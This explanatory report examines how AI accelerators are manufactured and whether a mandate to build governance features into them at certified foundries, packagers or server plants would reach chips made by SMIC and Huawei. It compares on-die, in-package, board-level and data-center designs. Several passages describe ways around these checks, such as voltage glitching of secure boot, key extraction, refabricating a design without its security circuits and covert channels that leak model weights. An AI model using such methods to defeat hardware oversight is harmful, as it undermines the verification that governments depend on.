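# AI Chips Made Outside Certified Foundries and Packagers: What a Manufacturing Mandate Would Miss

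## How an AI accelerator is made and what a manufacturing mandate asks for

An AI accelerator is a packaged computer chip built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data center GPUs are the best-known examples, and Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese one. Developers of the largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators at once, and very few companies can make them, so people who work on AI governance are interested in the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas an accelerator is a physical object that its owner can withhold. The paper also cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would cover only a small share of chips.

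Some proposals would require every powerful accelerator to have a governance feature, meaning hardware and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) that let an outside party verify or limit how or where a chip is used. A manufacturing-stage mandate requires manufacturers to build in this feature while making the accelerator, at plants that an authority has approved and can check. A few dozen plants are easier to monitor than every data center in the world. But China has its own plants, where SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei, and neither company needs a foreign certificate to keep operating.

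No such mandate is in force anywhere, so anyone judging how much it would cover has to rely on engineering designs, related laws, production estimates and the history of earlier controls.

### From design file to server

Nvidia, for example, designs the Blackwell GPU but owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a "fabless" strategy in which outside suppliers handle every phase of manufacturing. Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips designed by others, as a file that describes the shapes of the transistors and wires layer by layer. The foundry turns the file into a set of masks and uses light to print the patterns onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is then cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to the research organisation Epoch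 AI, so each Blackwell joins two of them.

Leading accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other factories make by stacking memory dies. HBM has to sit right beside the logic die because thousands of very fine wires connect them. An ordinary circuit board couldn't hold that many, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A Blackwell has eight HBM stacks around its two logic dies.

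Mounting all this on the interposer and enclosing it is called packaging, and the result is what most people mean by "a GPU". TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has its own packaging technology, called CoWoS. Elsewhere in the industry, a separate packager, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company, often does this work. Contract manufacturers then mount the package on a board with its power supply and connections, and fit the boards into servers. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 Blackwell GPUs.

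| Step | Nvidia's suppliers | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC's CoWoS process (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Board and server | Hon Hai and Wistron (Taiwan), Fabrinet (mainly Thailand) | Huawei's own large systems |

The second column mostly lists the countries where the companies are based, but their plants are more widely spread. Nvidia's supply chain is mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America, according to its annual report. The two columns are also not fully separate. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

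A mandate could attach at the die, at the package or at the board. The choice decides which companies have to open their doors.

### What a governance feature does

The literature usually calls these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes them as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help with policies such as usage restrictions and compliance checks. O'Gara and colleagues also count solutions delivered purely as firmware or driver updates, with no new silicon, as long as they use security circuits the chip already has.

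Location verification is the simpler of two common examples. A server at a known place sends the accelerator a challenge over the internet. The accelerator signs its reply with a private key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the region where the chip could be. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be distant or the network may be busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator who cannot rule out a forbidden location could assume the chip is there.

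Offline licensing goes further by limiting use. The accelerator runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that authorises a set amount of computation on one chip. A meter on the chip counts the work, for instance in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. The chip checks the licence's signature against the licensor's public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can alter. It also checks that the device number in the licence matches its own, and it rejects any licence with a lower serial number than the last one it used, so the owner cannot go back to an old one.

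Both examples depend on secrets and identifiers inside the device. If an owner can read the private key out of one accelerator and load it into another, the second can answer location challenges on behalf of the first. The main argument for acting at the factory is that someone trustworthy has to install and protect the keys before the owner takes delivery. The more ambitious designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), add a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

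### What certifying a plant would involve

Nvidia's suppliers already hold certificates from the International Organization for Standardization for things like quality control and reliability. These reassure customers who want good chips. A governance certificate would have to satisfy a rival government that suspects the plant, and perhaps the state behind it, of cheating.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, gives the fullest account of how that could work. It focuses on the plant that makes the guarantee processors. Where feasible, the plant's machines would be locked to the approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other design. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc could keep a person on site. A party other than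 the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites, and shipments would be in tamper-evident packaging.

Inspectors would also pull a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, test them hard and image some of them in detail to compare the silicon with the design. If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of devices and a cheat slips in *n* bad ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand, 1,000 bad devices give a 63 percent chance of discovery, 3,000 give 95 percent, and 100 give only about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting cheating in bulk than a handful of doctored chips. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model out of the protected system may take only one compromised device, which is why they combine sampling with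 the other checks.

The scheme also needs a registry of accelerators with the feature, AI-relevant chips without it, data centers, fabrication plants and some manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would make random visits. At a foundry, they would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips and that registered machines were still on their registered lines. An obvious further check at a packager would be to compare the logic dies that came in with the accelerators that went out.

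Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version would make it harder to compromise production than to tamper with chips after delivery. That seems plausible, but it applies only to plants whose owners let the inspectors in.

### The closest rules so far

The Chip Security Act is the U.S. bill closest to a manufacturing mandate, though it isn't one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not apply to an accelerator made in Arizona and installed in Texas. The "chip security mechanism" it requires can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the options include periodic audits at the buyer's site, so a chip could comply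 without any built-in feature.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has resisted even this looser duty, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill, which was not yet law, to the annual defense package.

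Meanwhile, Nvidia announced on 30 November, on its own initiative, that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location verification is therefore already in use, but as a seller's requirement for certain customers, applied after the chips have left the factory.

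### Coverage, and what to count

Coverage is the share of relevant AI computing power that carries the governance feature:

coverage = computing power of relevant accelerators with the feature ÷ computing power of all relevant accelerators

Every accelerator that has the feature counts as covered in the fraction, including those that have been smuggled and those whose owners have disabled the feature.

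The result depends heavily on the unit. One unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022. The following figures use Epoch AI's median estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 and leave out other makers. They assume that a mandate applied throughout the year, that every Nvidia accelerator carried the feature and that no Huawei accelerator did.

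| Unit | Nvidia | Huawei | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 80% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 23 million | 0.88 million | 96% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | about 68 million | about 3.9 million | 95% |

The mandate would miss one in five new accelerators (first row) but less than 4 percent of the new computing power (second row), because the average Nvidia chip in the estimate has the computing power of about 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend about 0.6.

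The bandwidth row counts Huawei's whole Ascend line for 2026, which is 750,000 chips at 1.6 terabytes per second, 430,000 at 3.2 and 320,000 at 4, or about 3.9 million terabytes per second in total. Epoch AI's comparison puts Huawei's bandwidth at only 1.4 percent of Nvidia's, but it counts just the 240,000 Ascends with Chinese-made HBM, at 4 terabytes per second each. Nvidia's total is 71 times the total for those chips, or about 68 million terabytes per second. Huawei lags less in bandwidth than in arithmetic performance, so coverage is slightly lower when measured by bandwidth.

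The right unit depends on the concern. Computing power suits concerns about training, because training a large model takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for generating answers from a finished model, which is often limited by how fast the chip can read the model from memory. A count of chips is mainly useful for planning inspections. All of these figures are uncertain. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's computing power could be as much as 6 percent of Nvidia's, which would put coverage at about 94 percent. Huawei's less mature software probably makes its chips weaker in practice than on paper. Including other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would lower coverage, while including other companies that use certified plants would raise it.

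### Four ways a chip can escape

The simplest way to get a chip without the required feature is for a known producer outside the regime to make it. SMIC's production for Huawei is public knowledge, so an inspector would have nothing to discover. If China stays out, its producers break no promise by leaving the feature off. Even China's joining would not settle the matter permanently. Aarne and Petrie concede that the technology could not stop a country with its own chip industry from going back to unprotected chips, and they expect members to renegotiate the thresholds continually.

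A hidden plant is a different problem, although its chips may be identical. In this case, a member state has declared some of its plants but is concealing another. The challenge is to find the concealed plant, using the equipment registry, surprise visits and national intelligence agencies. Finding it would prove a violation, unlike the existence of SMIC, which operates openly.

A mandate would also miss chips that fall below its legal definition. It has to specify which chips it covers, probably by a performance threshold, and a designer can aim just below that threshold or sell a powerful chip as a consumer product. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs because they think nobody could quietly gather enough of them to matter. They also think a threshold can work, arguing that after the United States revised its export definition in October 2023, smuggling replaced legal workarounds.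 If the coverage fraction counts only chips covered by the rule as "relevant", chips just below the threshold drop out of the denominator and coverage looks better than it is.

The last group is accelerators made before the rule began. There are many of them because production has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 and that Huawei made 800,000. If the imaginary mandate had started on 1 January 2026 and worked perfectly at Nvidia's suppliers, only 46 percent of the chips from 2025 and 2026 combined would carry the feature, compared with 80 percent of the chips from 2026 alone. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this pool grows with every year of delay, and they highly value features that an update can add to chips already in service. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by a recall and refit of some of the stock.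 They expect the census to find most of these chips, since a small number of multinational companies hold the great majority of them in large data centers, but they doubt it could ever prove that no government was keeping a secret stock.

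## Engineering analyses of fitting the feature on the die, in the package or on the board

A mandate's reach depends partly on where manufacturers fit the governance feature. The feature is hardest to remove when it is on the logic die, but only the companies that design and fabricate the die can put it there. A separate device on the board can work with a die from any foundry, including SMIC, but the owner may be able to remove it. This comparison is based on design studies and a few partial prototypes, so claims about how well a feature would resist attack are mostly predictions.

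### On the logic die

A feature on the die would build on secure boot, which many chips already have. When the accelerator powers up, code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon checks the firmware's digital signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an older version with a known flaw. The firmware controls how the chip behaves, so whoever signs it can set limits on the chip. The signer is normally the vendor, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a vendor could transfer this authority to an outside verifier by revoking the old keys.

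Attestation gives an outsider evidence of what the chip is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software, signs it with a private key that stays on the die, and sends it to the outsider, who checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. Baker and colleagues would extend this to whole workloads, so that the chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. Secure boot would also have to stop the owner from running a job and throwing away its certificate. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a commercial technology that combines secure boot with protected processing of encrypted data. Some of the necessary circuits may therefore already be in Chinese accelerators, though Huawei would normally sign the firmware.

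Offline licensing can also work on the die, and the quickest version needs no new silicon. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) lists three requirements: firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three, and the paper estimates that existing chips could support licensing within a year. A firmware update is the only die-level option for accelerators already in service. However, owners who expect the update to restrict their chips have a reason not to install it, and the older firmware would keep working.

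Firmware is also open to physical attack. An attacker can replace it and then disturb the supply voltage as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Designers can defend against it, for example by repeating the check several times.

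*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stronger version, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the die. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block checks licences independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks to restore the chip's full function. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, sees this redundancy as the design's strength. The design's weakness is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them.

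The designer and the foundry would both have to cooperate. Only the designer knows the layout well enough to add the blocks and make the rest of the chip depend on them. The foundry would then have to print the approved design unchanged and let someone check that it had. Whether another manufacturer could print the same chip with the feature deleted is a separate problem. Petrie and Aarne point out one advantage, which is that the feature is on the same mask as the rest of the die, so nobody can divert working dies before it is added.

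Putting the feature on the die is slow because nobody can add transistors to a finished die. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the older chips would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in computing power slowed. Until then, most of a die-level mandate's effect would depend on firmware.

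### The case against trusting the die

The main objection to on-die security arises when rivals have to rely on each other's chips. Baker and colleagues found that hardware security had a mixed record at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and for anchoring trust in hardware. Some products have improved, such as iPhones, which are much harder to break into than in the early 2010s. But AI chips seem to get less outside testing than their importance justifies.

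Baker and colleagues think accelerators are partly hard to secure by nature, because security competes with the need for speed and the designer's financial incentive to release the chip sooner. If the same chip runs the workload and verifies it, fixing the verification may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. The vendor can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but not a flaw in the circuits. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

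Researchers disagree about the small processors that Nvidia already puts on its GPUs. Petrie and Aarne consider them promising places for governance logic because they have direct access to the chip's state and an attacker would have trouble tampering with signals inside the die. Baker and colleagues note that the processors are general-purpose, while their interviewees would prefer a region reserved for security. Direct access does make the processors useful for governance, but their other duties give attackers more places to look for a flaw.

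A hostile manufacturer would be worse than a careless one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check a chip from design through fabrication and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. An attacker could, for example, change the chemical doping of the silicon, which leaves the layout looking normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) raises the same difficulty for any data center that two rival governments are supposed to trust. Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Intel or another supplier could have introduced a vulnerability, and it is unclear what evidence would satisfy both governments.

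This matters for SMIC even if China joins the mandate. China would have to believe that an American-designed feature contained no hidden off switch, and the United States would have to believe that the feature on a SMIC die really worked. Baker and colleagues think that existing on-die features might prove good enough for verification, or that a large effort could produce better ones in time. But they argue for separate devices because a small, slow monitoring chip can have an open design and a supply chain chosen for security, while the accelerator stays as it is.

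### In the package

One way to separate the two jobs is to put the security functions on their own small die, or chiplet, inside the accelerator's package. The chiplet could hold the private keys, check licences and sign reports, and it could come from a trusted foundry even if the logic die did not. If it only monitors a spare connection, a packager could leave it out and the accelerator would still run. To prevent that, the designer could make the logic die require a signed message from the chiplet before starting, but this again depends on a cooperative designer and foundry.

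Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a partial way around this, an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks that can observe data moving between the memory and the logic die. The chiplet could take snapshots of the memory, record the instructions sent to the GPU, or recompute a random sample of the work to check the owner's claims about it. Leading accelerators need HBM anyway, and Petrie and Aarne expect a memory-based design to transfer between accelerator types more easily than most alternatives. A designer might therefore have to change little on the logic die, and the memory maker and the packager would do most of the work.

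The position gives a very good view of the workload, but a lot of data passes through it. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting a data path, with authentication, by assuming about 75 operations for every byte:

share of the chip's computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

Encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11 percent of its 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Encrypting the traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, would take about 3 percent, and encrypting it on PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server, would take roughly 0.5 percent. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead, and a chiplet that only reads the traffic would have less to do. Still, the closer a monitoring device sits to the logic die, the more it can observe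 and the faster it has to be.

A certified packager could run several checks while assembling the accelerator, regardless of where the logic die came from. It could have each chiplet sign a random number, compare the chiplet's identity with the trusted foundry's list, and record which logic die the chiplet was mounted beside. A final test could confirm that the memory traffic passes through the chiplet.

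However, the packager receives a finished logic die and couldn't learn much about what is inside it, so an ordinary test could miss a hidden way around the chiplet. The packager would also need to guard against its own staff, since Ilhan and colleagues consider an attack in which someone substitutes a different die during packaging. The certification scheme would determine who approves packagers and on what evidence.

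Once the package is finished, the thousands of fine connections between the logic die and its memory protect the feature, because an owner who wanted to replace the monitored memory would have to take apart and rebuild one of the most difficult assemblies in the industry. The same connections make a retrofit impractical, so a package-stage mandate would miss existing accelerators. It would also miss any die that went to a packager outside the regime.

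### On the board or in the server

FlexHEG is the most detailed proposal for this stage, although parts of it could also go into the package or the die. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It checks claims about what the accelerator is doing and, if the parties agree, blocks work that breaks a rule. The rules can change, and the guarantee processor could, for example, stop the accelerator unless it received an authorised firmware update every three months.

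In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor is part of an "interlock", a component on the only path for data and instructions into or out of the accelerator. The interlock reads a copy of the traffic, and the guarantee processor compares it with the rules. The guarantee processor needs only a small fraction of the accelerator's speed. To double-check one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell, it would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The accelerator can remain a black box, which is useful when its designer won't share confidential details.

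Large training jobs use many accelerators, and a single one may show nothing but ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore have to know which accelerators are working together. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval.
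3. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient, and sends the copies.
4. The recipients' guarantee processors decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

An accelerator without a guarantee processor never receives a key, so it can't join a cluster of covered chips. But the procedure doesn't prevent uncovered chips, such as a thousand Ascends made by SMIC, from forming their own cluster and training a model.

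The guarantee processor has to be trustworthy. It can be much simpler than an accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design for each side to analyse. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. This would protect against one compromised supplier, but it would also give each supplier some chance to disrupt the machine.

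### Sealing the device

The secure enclosure has to prevent the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. One design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its resistance or capacitance, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the secret keys. It can also disable the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. Another method uses one-time electrical switches throughout the chip, but the designer has to build them into the die, so they can't be retrofitted.

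How strong the enclosure has to be depends on the opponent. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough against an owner who wants to cheat secretly, if inspectors return to check for it. An owner who has decided to leave the agreement openly won't care about a broken seal, so the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can remove it. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues likewise treat resistance to state-level attackers as an open research problem.

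Heat makes the engineering harder. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air, liquid or heat has to pass through the protective boundary without leaving room for a probe. Failures also make maintenance a problem. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single sealed accelerator would fail about every 5.7 years, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a failure about every 29 days. Not every failure would require opening the rack, and spare accelerators inside could take over from broken ones. Small enclosures avoid much of this trouble, but they have to fit closely around each model of accelerator and take longer to develop.

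### Adding the feature later

Some board-level devices can be added to accelerators that already exist, which is a large practical advantage. Petrie and Aarne consider several places for a guarantee processor. It could plug into a spare PCIe slot and read the accelerator's memory, though a skilled attacker might feed it false data along the way. It could replace the module that manages the server, which is easy to swap but off the main data path. They prefer the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already replaces the network cards in its Nvidia racks with its own, so a third party can make the physical change.

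A network card can monitor only what passes through it. In Nvidia's large racks, accelerators also exchange data directly over NVLink, and that traffic need not reach the card. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping every connection between accelerators would require redesigning proprietary parts, some of which share a package with the AI chip. It could also take one device per accelerator, which means millions of devices. Taps farther away would be cheaper but would leave more to infer.

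Petrie and Aarne mention retrofits for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. A retrofit for Huawei's Ascend would need its own adaptations, but it would not change the logic die, so SMIC could keep using the same masks. Huawei or the data center operator would still have to give the installers access to the servers. The installers would also need a way to stop the owner from later moving the accelerator to a server without the retrofit.

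Network taps can also sit at the edge of the data center. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, warns that even these separate devices are hard for rivals to trust. A tap on an optical cable needs a complex processor to turn light into bits, and arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides can trust. This is a serious answer to Baker and colleagues, since moving verification off the die reduces the trust problem but doesn't remove it.

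Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the problem by letting each side check the other's equipment. Their gateway handles all traffic between the accelerators and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message, using random numbers to which both sides contribute, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that nothing else has leaked.

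The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for confidential checks in a separate facility. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving the building unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the run itself.

The design cannot yet completely stop an operator from hiding information in the small variations of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak at most about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove much of this leakage. The design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other cable and radio link.

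The gateway treats an Ascend and a Blackwell the same way, so of these designs it depends the least on the chip's origin. It is also the least tied to any individual chip, so an accelerator will work normally if its owner moves it to a building without a gateway. Finding that building, or keeping unregistered chips out of it, falls to data center rules.

### What engineers have built

The prototypes cover parts of these systems. Petrie and Aarne report a FlexHEG prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, which can help identify a workload without changing the accelerator. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a presentation at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, reported tests of a physical tamper response on an Nvidia P100, a much older accelerator. The company TamperSec is developing tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware,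 according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes an end-to-end prototype of a simpler restriction on GPUs, a cap on the bandwidth between accelerators. The cap is meant to prevent large training runs while still allowing the chips to serve finished models, and the tests included workloads designed to evade it. The prototype is closer to a working governance feature than a design on paper is, but it controls how a cluster is connected and doesn't bind anything to a die.

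Cankaya and colleagues' 2026 software simulation of their gateway ran at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data center link carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Others have built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed, so the gap doesn't look fundamental. The complete gateway still needs a hardware demonstration, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

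On the die, secure boot and Confidential Computing are commercial products, but Ansari's April 2026 survey lists on-chip compute metering, including the FlexHEG version, among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne had wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop the technology. A government that wanted a mandate soon could require existing security functions or simple monitoring, but not FlexHEG, which isn't available as a finished product.

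### Whether a later stage reaches more chips

Fitting the feature in the package or on the board can technically reach more chips than fitting it on the die. A packager can put a guarantee chiplet beside a die from any foundry, if the design allows for one, and a server maker can seal any accelerator in an enclosure. But SMIC can make the logic die for an Ascend, a Chinese company can package it, and Huawei can install it in one of its own systems. If all of these companies stay outside the mandate, moving it from the foundry to the packager or the server plant would not catch these chips. In the earlier example for 2026, coverage would remain at 96 percent of new computing power at every stage.

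Adding the feature at a later stage changes what China would have to agree to. A die-level mandate would require Huawei to alter its processor and SMIC to open its production lines, and the other side would still have to trust the result. A board-level device would let Huawei keep its chip design secret and SMIC keep its foundry closed, but inspectors would need access to the server plant or the data center. That is also a large concession, but it seems easier to negotiate, and a board-level agreement could cover chips that SMIC has already made.

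A guarantee processor that requires no change to the logic die can't make the die depend on it, so anyone who gets the packaged accelerator out of its enclosure in working order can mount it on an ordinary board. Keys can keep that accelerator out of covered clusters, and inspectors may notice that it is missing. A small lock on the die that opened only for a signed message from the guarantee processor would make removal much less useful, but it would again require the designer and the foundry to cooperate.

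Fitting the feature later also leaves more time for theft. Dies can be stolen between the foundry and the packager, and finished packages on the way to the server plant. Parts stolen before the feature is fitted would work fully without it, but if a mandate required the feature on the die, a stolen die would still carry its lock.

A weaker bond between the feature and the die may be acceptable for verification. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* aims for enough confidence that large-scale violations would probably be detected. Removing thousands of accelerators from monitored racks is hard to hide. The bond matters much more for a mandate meant to control a chip wherever it goes, including after its owner has expelled inspectors.

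| Where the feature goes | Chips it can reach | Whose cooperation it needs | How firmly it is bound to the computing function | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die, new circuits | New dies from participating designers and foundries | Designer and foundry | Most firmly, if essential logic depends on it | Existing chips; dies from SMIC or any other foundry outside the regime |
| Logic die, firmware update | Existing and new chips with suitable security circuits | The company that signs the firmware, and owners who install it | Moderately; physical attacks on secure boot may work | Chips without those circuits; chips whose owners refuse the update |
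| Package | New accelerators with dies from any foundry, if the design accommodates the chiplet | Packager, usually the designer, and the memory maker if the chiplet sits under HBM | Firmly if data must pass through the chiplet; weakly if it only listens | Existing accelerators; dies that go to packagers outside the regime |
| Board or server | New accelerators from any foundry, and some existing ones | Server maker or data center operator; sometimes the designer | Depends on the enclosure; an unmodified accelerator works if removed intact | Accelerators in servers that nobody has fitted; those diverted before fitting |
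| Data center network tap | Any accelerator in a monitored building | Data center operator, with inspectors on site | Not bound to the chip | Accelerators in other buildings; results that leave by hidden channels |

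## Whether the feature could be left out when a design is made elsewhere

A governance feature on the logic die works only on dies that contain it. Suppose a mandate covered TSMC, and Nvidia's next accelerator had licence-checking circuits throughout its silicon. Someone with the design files, such as an employee at a foreign branch of Nvidia or a thief, might ask SMIC to make a version without those circuits. How far they got would depend heavily on which files they had.

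### What the design files contain

Engineers first describe a chip in text that looks much like software. This description, the register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what each block stores and calculates on every tick of the clock, but not its shape or position. A program then translates the RTL code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for one manufacturing process. Other programs place the cells and draw the wires. The finished drawing, called the layout, goes to the foundry.

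| File | What it describes | How much it depends on the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| RTL code | What the circuits do | Little, apart from memories and interfaces |
| Netlist | Which standard cells the chip uses and how they connect | Heavily, because the cells belong to one process |
| Layout | The shape and position of everything on each layer | Completely |

One RTL design can therefore lead to several layouts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests deliberately producing more than one layout of its security blocks, so that a single flaw would not compromise the whole chip. Tesla's AI5 processor will also come in slightly different versions from TSMC and Samsung because the two companies turn designs into physical form differently, according to an Elon Musk post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made*. Tesla wants its software to run identically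 on both.

### Why a layout belongs to one foundry

A layout has to follow the rules of one process, such as the minimum distance between two wires. These rules differ between foundries even when their processes share a name, because "7 nanometres" now names a generation, or node, rather than a measurement. The OECD notes that process technologies are not interchangeable even within the same node.

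For example, SMIC could not simply have printed Huawei's existing layout for the Ascend 910 on its 7-nanometre process, because features in it would have been too close together. Transistors at this scale form on thin ridges of silicon called fins. eeNews Europe reports that SMIC's fin spacing is looser than that of N7+, the TSMC process used to make the original Ascend 910. According to the industry site SemiWiki, SMIC's fins are even farther apart than those in TSMC's older 10-nanometre process, yet its standard cells are only 6 wiring tracks tall, compared with 8.25 for TSMC's.

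The two foundries' methods are still related. Manners (2022), in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, quotes the teardown firm TechInsights, which thought SMIC's process looked like "a close copy" of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. The resemblance may have made it easier for Huawei's engineers to adapt, but they would still have had to choose new cells, place and wire them again, and check that every signal arrived within one clock cycle. The foundry would then have needed new masks and test chips.

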